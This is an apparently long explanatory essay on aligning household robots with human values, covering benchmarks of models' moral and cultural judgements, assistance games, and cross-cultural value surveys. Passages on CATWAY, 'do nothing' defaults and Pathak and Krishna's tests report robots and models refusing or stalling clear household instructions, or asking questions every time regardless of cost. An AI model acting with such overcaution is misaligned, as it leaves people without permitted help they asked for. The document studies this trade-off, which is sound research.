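Most language models learn mainly from English text, and Farid and colleagues measured how this affects their moral judgements. They tested 13 open-weight models in six languages. In their most informative test, the correct answers came from speakers of each language rather than from translated American opinions. The scores are F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

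| Language | Agreement with speakers of that language (F1) |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Some of this gap may reflect a weaker command of the language rather than foreign values. The model whose reasoning the team examined most closely wrote shorter explanations in Hindi. But it also reasoned in much the same way across cultures, mostly weighing consequences in five of the six languages and putting more emphasis on duty only in Hindi. Whatever the cause, a robot that used one of these models would predict a Hindi-speaking family's judgements poorly. The largest commercial models, which the team did not test, may do better.

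Robots also have to recognise norms by sight. For *NORMVIZ*, Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2026) created 3,272 pairs of images that differ in one culturally important detail. For example, in Japan a gift plate decorated with four fish can offend because the word for "four" sounds like the word for "death", but a plate with three fish is unremarkable. Models had to decide whether each image followed a local norm, broke one or was neutral, and got credit only if they classified both images in a pair correctly. Annotators from each of the 16 countries covered checked the answers.

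The best of the 21 models, Gemini 3.0 Flash, got 25.3% of pairs right, compared with 11% for random guessing. The models did worst on countries such as India, Indonesia and Kenya. When the researchers replaced the images with written descriptions, the best score rose to 45.3%, so trouble interpreting images explains only part of the failure. Google DeepMind's July 2026 robot planner builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a later model in the same line that may do better.

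Training a small model on 64,000 generated images with explanations raised its score from 14.9% to 27.7%, above that of Gemini 3.0 Flash. But suitable examples are scarce. Real photographs make up only 7.2% of the benchmark, partly because people seldom photograph a breach of etiquette and label it as one. Even a model with a perfect score would only know what most annotators in a country thought, and a family may not share the majority's view.

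### When two rules conflict

A constitution can suit a family perfectly and still contain rules that conflict. One of the generated constitutions tells the robot to respect other people's privacy and also to promote safety by sharing relevant information. Suppose a robot changing the sheets finds a cigarette lighter under a teenager's mattress, and she asks it not to tell her father. Telling him would break the privacy rule, but keeping quiet would break the safety rule. A check that rejects any rule-breaking action would reject both, even though the robot has to do one or the other.

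Asimov wrote about the same difficulty in the story that introduced his laws. A robot ordered to fetch fuel from a dangerous pool runs in circles around the pool because the order pulls it in and the danger pushes it away. It stops only when a man walks into danger, which triggers its stronger duty to protect humans.

Ranking the rules strictly would prevent the circling, but a robot that always put safety first would never carry hot soup, just as the million-point penalty for harming the cat kept the earlier robot from crossing the kitchen. If the rules aren't ranked, the choice depends on the priorities the model learned from its training text, and different planners resolve such household conflicts differently.

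Sermanet and colleagues' program is designed to exclude conflicting rules when it assembles a constitution. Later amendments make the rules broader and more alike, and the team leaves detecting new conflicts to future work. Their constitutions also include instructions for the robot to seek guidance when a situation is unfamiliar or complex. That is often sensible, but if the robot asks the father what to do about the lighter, he learns about the lighter.

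## Acting when the robot is unsure what people value

A robot told to seek guidance still has to decide when a question is worth the interruption, and what to do if nobody is there to answer. It can work this out by treating its uncertainty about what people want as part of the problem it has to solve. The main framework for this is the *assistance game*, a model in which a person and a robot both aim to maximise the person's reward function, which only the person knows at the start.

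### One reward, known to one player

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, set out the best-known version in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They objected that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes the person acts as if the robot weren't there, for example by making coffee as efficiently as possible, which is a poor way to teach. The owner would teach better by explaining the steps and showing the robot where the spare coffee is, and the robot should be able to ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

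In their game, chance first draws a situation $s_0$ and a parameter $\theta$, which stands for what the person wants. The person sees $\theta$ and the robot doesn't, though both know how likely each value was. At every step each of them chooses an action, sees what the other did, and receives the same reward. Together they try to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big],$$

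where $a^H_t$ is the person's action and $a^R_t$ the robot's. The formula contains no bonus for teaching or for asking questions. They pay off only because a robot that knows more about $\theta$ is more useful.

Planning for two players who know different things is usually extremely hard, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this game reduces to a planning problem for a single agent. That agent is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except $\theta$. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a set of rules, such as "if you want coffee, grind beans; if you want tea, fill the kettle". Because only $\theta$ is hidden, the coordinator has to consider only the combinations of situation and $\theta$. A kitchen with 1,000 possible situations and 20 possible reward functions has 20,000 such combinations. The robot can therefore act optimally based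 on the current situation and its current probabilities for $\theta$, without remembering everything that led to them.

The single-agent problem can still be very hard to solve, because the coordinator chooses among whole rulebooks. The proof also assumes that the person and the robot agree on their strategies in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible in reality.

### Why the person should teach

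They also proved that acting as well as possible is not always the best way to show a robot what one wants. In their example, a person who values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49 makes two of these items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

| Person makes | Worth | Robot concludes and makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | Staples matter more: 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.9 |
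| One of each | 1.00 | Both matter equally: 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.0 |

An expert working alone would make two staples. Making one of each instead loses the person 0.02 but gains 4.1, because the robot then makes a better guess about what the person values. This trade is worthwhile whenever a paperclip's value is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Most IRL methods assume that people act like the expert working alone, and that assumption may fail for the people who best understand how a robot learns.

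In simulations with 500 random reward functions, the robot performed better after learning from a teaching demonstrator than from an expert one. The expert went straight to the best spot on a grid and stayed there, while the teacher also visited other good spots.

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, added a robot that expects to be taught. In their simulated kitchen, a person wants soup but the robot believes the goal is salad. The person waits instead of adding spinach. Someone who wanted salad would have added it, so a robot that expects teaching takes the pause as a sign of soup. A robot using standard IRL sees the same pause and fails to work out the recipe. With four possible recipes, the success rates were:

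| How reliably the simulated person chose well | Standard IRL | Teaching person, interpreting robot |
|---|---|---|
| Barely (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| Fairly (β = 2.5) | 38% | 70% |
| Very (β = 5) | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

These simulated people behaved exactly as the interpreting robot's model assumed. A real cook may pause because the phone rang.

Expecting to be taught can also rescue a robot that starts out confident and wrong. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a person and a robot who have two blocks left to place, one each. The person's shape needs both blocks at the side, but the robot suspects another shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. The person puts a block at the side. That is the only good move for the right shape and one of two good moves for the wrong one, so a robot using standard IRL raises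 its probability for the right shape from $b$ to at most

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

If $b$ was 0.3, it rises to 0.46, and the robot still completes the wrong shape. Once the robot is more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, nothing the person does with that one block can correct it. A robot that expects the person to teach reasons that someone who wanted the wrong shape would have put the block on top, so it switches to the right one. The proof requires a nearly perfect teacher. Other researchers worry that a robot that expects teaching will misread people who aren't trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it at least responds more to what people do.

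All these games are tiny. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), most earlier work had around ten possible goals or fewer, while its environment has about $10^{400}$. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods with guarantees for a version of the game played over many rounds, so computing power may be a smaller obstacle than predicting how real people teach.

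### Whether to ask about the letters

Suppose a robot tidying a cupboard finds a box of old letters. Throwing them out to clear the space gains 5 points if nobody wants them, but loses 100 if somebody treasures them. The robot puts the probability that somebody treasures them at 0.1. Asking first loses 1 point because it takes somebody's time.

| Action | Nobody wants them (0.9) | Somebody treasures them (0.1) | Average |
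|---|---|---|---|
| Throw them out | 5 | −100 | −5.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then act on the answer | 4 | −1 | 3.5 |

The robot should ask. *Value of Information* (2026) gives the general rule, which comes from decision theory. If $b$ is the robot's current belief, $b_y$ its belief after answer $y$, $EU$ the expected reward and $c$ the cost of asking, a question $q$ has the net value

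$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[\max_a EU(a \mid b_y)\big] - \max_a EU(a \mid b) - c.$$

For the letters this is 4.5 − 0 − 1 = 3.5. The gain comes entirely from the chance that the answer changes what the robot does. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that a question has no positive information value if its answer would change nothing. Asking who wrote the letters would be pointless if the robot would throw them out regardless.

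The robot might wrongly put the probability at 0.001, perhaps because its model of people's behaviour is wrong or because it learned in homes where people throw old paper away. Throwing the letters out then scores 4.9 and asking scores 4.0, so the robot throws them out without asking. If the true probability is 0.1, this loses 5.5 points on average, although the robot expected to gain 4.9.

The robot's estimate can be quite far off without causing this, because asking is the best of the three actions for any probability between 0.01 and 0.8. But uncertainty protects the family only if the robot gives enough probability to the possibility that turns out to be right. If it gives that possibility a probability of zero, further evidence won't help, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability, and the result will always be zero.

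The family may not discover the error until the letters are gone. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) note in *Value Alignment Verification* that research on assistance games aims for the robot to learn the right values eventually but offers no way to check whether it has. They propose a short "driver's test" for robots and prove that one exists for a robot that maximises a weighted sum of features it shares with the human tester. If sentimental value isn't among those features, the guarantee does not apply.

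*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which reward function a person has is different from being unsure whether the person has one. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values cannot be measured on a common scale. The man torn between his mother's health and her rest may have no $\theta$ for a robot to discover. This is a fair criticism of the mathematics, but the robot still has reason to ask about the letters, since the owner only has to know whether she wants them.

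### Doing nothing as the default

Doing nothing is better than throwing the letters out, so Russell's suggestion that a robot do nothing where values conflict seems sensible. But Russell had doubts about it, and in the Quanta Magazine interview he immediately added that "we will have to build in these value functions".

Inaction has consequences. Suppose two parents disagree about whether the robot may touch the stove, and a tea towel catches fire on it. Or suppose a guest reaches for a cake with nuts in it, and the robot knows about her allergy but has instructions never to discuss anyone's health. In both cases, doing nothing is probably the worst choice. Inaction can also favour one side of a quarrel. If the robot does nothing about the lighter under the teenager's mattress, she gets what she asked for and her father doesn't.

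"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. For a robot carrying a pan of hot oil, it could mean cutting power to the motors, which could spill the oil, or freezing, which could leave the pan above a toddler. Putting the pan down at the back of the counter is safer, but it is an action. Similarly, if a robot has locked the back door every night for a year and the parents start arguing about whether to leave it open for their son, doing nothing could mean not locking the door, which lets him in, or locking it as usual, which keeps him out. Engineers have to choose which of these is the baseline.

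A robot that stopped at every disagreement would do few chores, because people disagree even about how to fold towels. It might also annoy its owners, since a user study cited in *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) found that people prefer a robot that tries something to one that refuses.

A better default is to prefer actions that people can undo. Suppose the robot can move the letters to the cellar. This scores 4 points if nobody wants them, because someone still has to throw them out later, and loses 2 if somebody has to fetch them back. With a 0.1 probability that someone treasures the letters, moving them scores 3.4 on average, almost as much as asking, and the robot can do it when nobody is home. A robot that estimates the probability at 0.001 would still calculate that throwing them out is better by 0.9 points. So engineers have a reason to make reversibility a fixed rule instead of leaving it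 to the calculation. The rule gives up at most about a point per box, and it saves the letters even when the robot's estimate is badly wrong.

The rule has limits. The robot has to know which actions it can undo. Paper stored in a damp cellar will be ruined, and the robot cannot take back what it has told a father about his daughter. In emergencies, the default should be to act, so the robot needs a short list of things it does without waiting for agreement, such as warning people about a fire.

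### Asking in proportion to the stakes

When the robot can neither undo an action nor safely skip it, asking is usually the best reply to a conflict or a doubt. Derner's CATWAY decides between acting, asking and refusing by putting a cost on every mistake:

| The robot's response | Clear instruction | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries it out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Asks | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
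| Refuses | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The program estimates the probability of each kind of instruction and picks the response with the lowest expected penalty. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is ambiguous, the robot acts once it is more than 83% sure that the instruction is clear. If the doubt is about safety, it must be about 95% sure that the instruction is safe. The penalties reflect priorities rather than measurements, so an owner could change them. For example, doubling the penalty for asking lowers the 83% threshold to 71%.

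Derner tested this on written instructions with three small language models. On household instructions, the program's average penalty was 0.28, compared with 0.83 when the models simply chose a response and 0.57 when a prompt told them the penalties. The program carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests, but the plain models carried out only one, so avoiding unsafe actions accounted for little of its advantage. It carried out only 72% of clear household instructions straight away, compared with 92% for the plain models, and an owner might find that tiresome.

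A robot can ask fewer questions if it chooses them better. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistance game around a language model. Their method generates possible wishes, simulates the user's answers, and asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences such as "use non-dairy milk", it satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences. A model trained specially to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked five times as many, while a model that always asked did about six points worse than the new method. The lead over the model that always asked depended on showing the new method examples of other users' preferences. Without them, it only matched that model, though it asked an eleventh as many questions.

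In a separate question-answering test, the method asked fewer questions when users could correct it afterwards. This supports the case for reversible actions, which leave time for a correction. But the users in both tests were simulated, and the cooking robot asked all its questions before it started.

Language models don't seem to make this trade-off well by themselves. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) gave six small open models a choice between fixing a failed task and asking a person what went wrong. The penalty was 1 for a correct repair and 3 for a question, and a wrong repair added 10. With those penalties, a robot should ask if its own diagnosis has less than a 59% chance of being right. If the penalty for a question is 6, the threshold falls to 24%. None of the models adjusted properly. Qwen2.5-VL asked every time, whatever the penalty, while Llama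 3.2 asked in only 19% to 29% of cases, even when the penalty for asking was low. The models' stated confidence did not predict whether they were right, so Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision on measured accuracy.

Larger models can ask too few questions. In a task where a helper told the model where to place pieces, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 asked for clarification in 6% of turns with images and 9% with text, too rarely to show that it asked at the right moments. Prompting can also make a model ask too many. In *PACT* (2026), models given a few worked examples often kept asking at a high rate, especially when the scene or the person changed.

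### What a question costs the household

Using a single penalty for each question is a simplification. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) separates the penalty for delay, the penalty for interrupting and the time it takes to answer. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the penalty for interrupting jumps after each question and then falls steadily, which stops a robot from asking about the letters, the photographs and the shoebox within one minute. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) sets a fixed limit on interruptions by software assistants and counts a question as avoidable if the assistant could have looked up the answer.

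Robots can find out a good deal without asking anyone. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) suggests that a robot ask a person when the intention is unclear, but observe when it is unsure what an action will do. In Pathak and Krishna's simulations, a program that read the robot's force sensors identified why an object had slipped from the gripper in 99% of cases, compared with 55% from camera images. Sensors can't detect whether somebody treasures the letters, so that question is worth interrupting someone to ask.

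People must also be able to answer the robot's questions, and the robot must understand their answers. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh warn in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) that hard questions lead to wrong or hesitant answers and more rounds of questions. Their robot asks about visible qualities such as colour or shape. In Pathak and Krishna's tests, asking one question raised the models' accuracy to between 70% and 81%, but the scripted replies used the same words as the models' list of options. When the replies implied the cause in everyday language, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 79% to 54%. An owner asked about the letters may well say "those were my mother's", and the robot has to understand that this means keep them.

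## What people across cultures agree and disagree about

A robot that takes "those were my mother's" to mean "keep them" assumes that people treasure what their parents leave behind. It can't learn every such assumption separately in each home, and Russell's "cross-section of human values" presupposes that people who have never met share many values. Psychologists and anthropologists have looked for these shared values for decades by asking people what matters to them and reading descriptions of how societies live.

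### Ten values in a circle

The best-known theory of human values comes from Shalom Schwartz, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. *Basic Human Values* distinguishes ten broad values that people in all cultures recognise. To measure them, researchers ask people to rate 56 or 57 items, such as honesty, wealth and obedience, as guiding principles in their own lives. Each item has a short explanation, and the ratings run from −1 (opposed to my principles) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). The score for each value is the average rating of its items.

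The ten values form a circle, in this order: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition (which share a segment), benevolence, and universalism. People who rate one value highly tend to rate its neighbours highly too. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict, because one action can seldom serve both. For example, a family can't both keep to grandmother's Sunday menu and try something new every Sunday. So if a robot learns that a resident loves novelty, that is weak evidence that the resident cares less about custom.

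Schwartz and two co-authors concluded that the circle "fits somewhat less well in less developed societies". Strack and Dobewall questioned the word "somewhat" and proposed an impartial measure of the fit, using European survey data from 33 countries.

### A similar ranking in most countries

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, asked whether people in different countries also rank the ten values in the same order. Their data came from samples of the general public in 13 countries, about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56, and about 19,000 students in 54.

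| Value | What it aims at | Rank, general public | Rank, teachers | Rank, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself | 2= | 2 | 2 |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | 2= | 3 | 3 |
| Security | Safety and stability | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | 5 | 5 | 6 |
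| Achievement | Success by society's standards | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Tradition | The customs of one's culture or religion | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Power | Status and control over others | 10 | 10 | 10 |

They then compared each country's ten scores with the average of the other countries. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the general public, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students, where 1 means an identical pattern. Their explanation is that groups can't survive unless their members help one another, so parents and teachers everywhere try hardest to instil benevolence.

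The main exception was Africa, where the mean correlation with the worldwide ranking was 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. In every black African sample, the average teacher or student put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little weight, as did the average student in Fiji and the Philippines. Answers in some of these samples were unreliable, perhaps because rating abstract words on a nine-point scale is an odd task. But the African samples resembled one another closely (0.92 and 0.94), so poor data can't be the whole explanation. If a company built the worldwide ranking into its robots, they would have the wrong top value for the average teacher in Uganda.

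Two groups can differ in their values even when their average scores are highly correlated. The average scores of teachers and students correlate at 0.93, yet the two groups differ significantly on eight of the ten values. A national average can also describe hardly anybody in the country. If half the people ranked tradition first and the other half ranked it last, its average rank would be in the middle.

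### How little a passport tells

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, therefore looked at individuals as well as averages. They combined three sets of data, each with a different questionnaire: 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries. The share of variation that lies between countries is

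$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the country averages and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance among people within a country. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, summarise the result as 2% to 12% on average.

Even when country accounts for 12% of the variance in a value, two people from different countries typically differ by only about 7% more than two people from the same country, since $\sqrt{1/0.88} \approx 1.07$. When it accounts for 2%, they differ by about 1% more. Fischer and Schwartz concluded that people in different countries agree more than they disagree, and that culture doesn't determine values, at least in the strong sense some researchers had claimed. Conformity was the only value that looked like a good marker of culture. A robot can therefore infer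 very little about what matters most to each member of a family from the country the family comes from.

This finding concerns how people rate words such as "security" and "equality". Their judgements of particular conduct can depend much more on their country. In *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad*, Evans, Lesage and colleagues (2026) report on Pew Research Center surveys that asked more than 30,000 people in 25 countries to judge nine behaviours. In Germany, 5% called homosexuality morally unacceptable, compared with 93% in Indonesia. If equal numbers of people from these two countries answered, and "unacceptable" counted as 1 and any other answer as 0, country would account for 77% of the variation. For extramarital affairs, which 55% in Germany and 92% in Indonesia called unacceptable, it would account for 18%. These figures are much higher than they would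 be for most pairs of countries, because Germany and Indonesia are near the extremes. Even so, a low figure for abstract values doesn't guarantee a low one for everything people care about.

### Seven rules in sixty societies

Questionnaires only reach people who can fill them in. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, instead used ethnographies, the detailed accounts anthropologists write after living among a people. The paper's theory is that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. It predicts that people everywhere will think well of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting what others already possess.

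The team searched more than 600 sources on 60 societies for passages that showed whether people considered such behaviour good or bad. Of 962 moral judgements, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where a person who stole openly could be admired for being fearless. Most of the seven rules appeared in most of the societies, in every region of the world.

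This is strong evidence that no known society regards helping one's family or returning a favour as wrong in general, but weaker evidence about how people live by these rules. Ethnographers choose what to write down, and a society whose records never mention fairness doesn't count as a counterexample. The study also didn't measure which rule takes priority when two conflict, for example when a superior orders an unfair division. And because the team used the theory to choose the seven behaviours in advance, it didn't test rules about sex, food or animals. Evans and colleagues found some of the widest disagreement about sexual conduct, so the two sets of results are compatible.

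### Who should die when the brakes fail

In the Moral Machine, an online game, players saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and decided which of two groups it should kill. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences overall were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

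The team grouped 130 countries by the pattern of their answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe. Players in the Eastern cluster, which included Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan, had a much weaker preference for sparing the young than players elsewhere. In the Southern cluster, which included much of Latin America, the preference for sparing people over pets was much weaker than in the other two. Players in all three clusters leaned the same way on these questions, but some preferences were stronger than others.

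The players were volunteers with internet access, and many were young, male and university-educated, so their answers don't represent whole countries. The game also forced them to choose between two groups. A player who thought age should make no difference couldn't say so and had to choose at random or by some other feature. The scenarios have little to do with housework, and they don't show whether people would want a robot at home to make such choices.

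### Values that are moving apart

Companies could expect disagreements about robots to fade if people's values were becoming more alike. The best long-run evidence on this comes from the World Values Survey, which has covered religion, family, politics and morals since 1981. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed the answers of 406,185 people in 76 countries up to 2022. They converted the answers to 40 questions to a common scale from 0 to 1, averaged them within each country, and measured the spread of the country averages in each round of the survey.

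Countries' average answers moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in a child. When researchers first surveyed Australia and Pakistan, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis chose obedience as important. In the latest surveys, the figures were 18% and 49%. People in the two countries may therefore differ on whether a household robot should side with a parent against a ten-year-old.

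Disagreement grew mostly between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, while neighbouring countries became more alike. Jackson and Medvedev found that disagreement rose within some countries and fell within others. The divergence between countries also slowed, and on the seven most divisive questions it levelled off in the later rounds. This finding depends on which 40 questions the survey happened to repeat, so it does not show that values diverged on everything.

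Evans and colleagues compared views in 22 countries in 2013 and 2025, and found that people in half of them had become less likely to call divorce wrong. The share who called it wrong fell from 59% to 30% in Kenya but rose from 53% to 65% in India. The World Values Survey planned its eighth round for 2024 to 2026. Some countries have published their results, but a worldwide comparison will have to wait for the rest. In Greece, diaNEOsis found more interest in politics than in the previous round.

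Many of the differences occur within households. In Greece, 40% of men but 20% of women called homosexuality unacceptable. In Spain and South Korea, women were 22 percentage points more likely than men to object to pornography. In Mexico, 70% of adults without a secondary education thought using marijuana was wrong, compared with 39% of those with one. Even religion is only a rough guide to people's moral views, since 93% of Muslims in Indonesia considered abortion wrong, compared with a third of Muslims in Israel.

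### Agreeing on the word and disagreeing in the kitchen

The easiest mistake to make with these findings is to conclude that people who share a value will want the same thing. Take two families who both rank safety above independence. Letting a nine-year-old use the stove gains 5 points of independence and loses 3 points of safety. If the first family gives safety a weight of 0.6 and independence 0.4, the result is

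$$0.4 \times 5 - 0.6 \times 3 = 0.2,$$

and the child may cook. If the second family's weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the result is −0.6, and the child may not. A survey of rankings would record no difference between them.

People may also disagree about whom a value applies to. In earlier research cited in the supplement to Curry and colleagues' study, loyalty to the local community was moderate or higher in 77 of 83 societies, but loyalty to the wider society reached that level in only 60 of 84. Hanel and colleagues cite a finding that people in Turkey value equality as much as other Europeans do but support equality between men and women less. A robot told that a household believes in equality would still have to find out whether daughters and sons should get the same chores, and whether the cleaner should eat at the table.

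What a value requires can also vary from place to place. Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and Britain to describe situations in which various values mattered. For protecting the environment, 62% of the Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, but only 3% of the Indians did. Few contrasts were that large. Answers also varied a lot within each country. No example came up in even half of the Indian participants' answers, although many of them may have struggled to write in English.

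In a second study, 677 Brazilian and British students matched 138 such examples to the values behind them. Brazilians chose the intended value for 94 examples, and the British did so for 110 of the 137 they saw. So most people could recognise the value behind an example they wouldn't have thought of themselves. But a few examples meant different things to the two groups. For instance, 83% of the British students linked living your own life and not following the crowd to freedom, while 84% of the Brazilians linked it to self-discipline. A robot could usually explain its choice to a family by naming the value behind it, but it couldn't reliably predict from that value what the family would choose.

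Norms don't close this gap either, because people may disagree about how binding they are. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) describes situations in which a local norm conflicts with a personal preference. For example, everyone at an Ethiopian meal of *doro wat* eats from a shared dish, but one person would prefer a separate portion. When people in five countries judged such cases, they agreed with one another least about cases set in their own culture. This may be because insiders know when people ignore a norm in practice, while outsiders may know only the norm.

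### Which parts of the cat judgement are universal

None of these researchers asked about cooking a pet, so any answer has to be inferred from their findings. Two parts of the judgement have broad support. Feeding hungry children is considered good wherever people approve of helping kin, which is everywhere as far as anyone knows. The cat also belongs to the family, so killing it without permission would break the rule about respecting other people's property. A robot could use these two rules alone to reach the right decision, which is to find another way to make dinner.

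But the rule about possession protects the cat only as property, like the toaster. It doesn't protect a stray, and it would let the robot cook the cat if the owner agreed. Most people who are horrified by Russell's example are thinking of the cat itself, or of the children's love for it, and people agree less about these concerns than about possession. People in parts of China and Vietnam eat cats, though they may be as attached to a pet as anyone else. Whether an animal is a companion, a mouse-catcher or food depends on the place, the household and sometimes the particular animal.

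How much the cat's life matters also depends on the circumstances. Players of the Moral Machine generally spared people over pets, and many families facing starvation would probably make the same choice, with great sorrow. The robot's plan is monstrous because the fridge is empty on an ordinary evening, when the shops are open. Nearly everything else about living with a cat varies from place to place, including whether it may walk on the worktop, sleep in a child's bed or have an expensive operation at sixteen.

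### Whether the common core is enough

Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity* quotes Curry as saying that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code". A TVOL article (2018) adds that recognising this could help people of different cultures understand one another. The idea is of some use for household robots. A robot that respected possessions would have refused both to cook the cat and to empty the neighbour's freezer, without needing a separate penalty for each. The shared code also gives the robot a sensible starting guess in a new home, which it can correct as it gets to know the people there.

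Critics can reply that the core is too general to determine what a robot should do. When the robot finds the lighter under the teenager's mattress, helping kin could mean telling her father or protecting her confidence. Deferring to superiors favours the father, while respecting possessions suggests leaving the lighter where it is. People in all 60 societies might endorse all these rules and still give opposite advice. Schwartz's values have the same problem, because placing benevolence first doesn't settle which family member the robot should be benevolent to.

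The critics are right about such cases, but the core is still useful because it rules out many terrible actions, including some that an engineer would forget to list. It rarely determines which of the remaining actions to choose, and in a home where nobody is in danger, most decisions are choices among those remaining actions.

### Disagreement and the absence of a right answer

Philosophers distinguish *descriptive relativism*, the claim that different societies make deeply different moral judgements, from *moral relativism*, the claim that a moral judgement can be correct only by the standards of some society or person. The surveys support descriptive relativism on sexual conduct and the obedience of children, but count against it on helping one's family.

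Moral relativism doesn't follow from disagreement alone. People once disagreed about whether doctors should wash their hands, and one side was right. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), the philosopher J. L. Mackie made a more careful argument, that differences between moral codes are easier to explain by people's different ways of life than by most people misperceiving objective values. The argument is strongest where people would still disagree if they knew the same facts and reasoned with equal care. Surveys can't show how often that is so. For example, two families who disagree about whether a nine-year-old should use the stove may disagree only because their stoves are different.

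Neither agreement nor disagreement about a moral rule proves whether the rule is correct. Many societies agreed for centuries that slavery was acceptable. If Curry and colleagues are right that people share seven rules because the rules help them cooperate, that explains why the rules are common, but it would take a further argument to show that they are correct.

The Kenyan figures also illustrate a problem with moral relativism. If the majority's standards made divorce right or wrong, then divorce was wrong in Kenya in 2013 and no longer wrong by 2025, and neither majority could have been mistaken. Many people on both sides of the question would reject that, since they think the other side is mistaken. A robot that followed the majority in each country would treat a gay couple's home as ordinary in Germany and as shameful in Indonesia. The percentages would help predict how many neighbours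 approved, but it would take a further argument to show that the robot was treating the couple as it should.

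## Value conflicts in the home: what people want and what robot models choose

A few researchers have asked people about choices that national opinion on issues like divorce can't guide, such as whether a robot should burst into the bathroom when a pipe breaks. More recently, others have given similar choices to the kinds of model that plan a robot's actions.

### Fifteen dilemmas for robot owners

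Li, Milani and colleagues surveyed 301 people in the United States and 435 in China for *Perceptions of Domestic Robots’ Normative Behavior Across Cultures* (2019). Everyone read 15 short scenarios in which a household robot could follow one norm only by neglecting another. They rated each scenario's two or three possible actions separately, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so they could approve of several actions or of none.

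The scenarios draw on ten norms: safety, consideration for people's feelings, privacy, security of sensitive information, efficiency, compliance with social rules, obedience to the owner's commands, accommodation (adjusting to what people are doing), honesty, and loyalty to the owner's interests.

In one scenario, the respondent is hosting a dinner, and the robot works out from the conversation that a guest may be allergic to something in the dish. The robot can interrupt and tell everyone, which puts safety first; quietly tell the owner, which spares people's feelings; or do nothing, since interrupting is bad manners. Respondents in the United States and China both most favoured quietly telling the owner. But doing nothing scored only 1.66 in the United States, while in China it scored 4.21, slightly above the middle of the scale.

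The table gives the average ratings Li and colleagues reported for each country. The last column gives the share of the variation among all 736 respondents explained by nationality.

| Situation | What the robot does | US | China | Explained by nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guest may have an allergy | Interrupts to tell everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 | 5.7% |
| | Does nothing | 1.66 | 4.21 | 39.0% |
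| Fire or burst pipe while the owner is in the bathroom | Goes straight in | 5.35 | 4.56 | 3.9% |
| | Knocks first | 4.32 | 4.79 | 1.5% |
| Somebody asks what it thinks of an outfit | Answers honestly | 5.40 | 4.69 | 4.8% |
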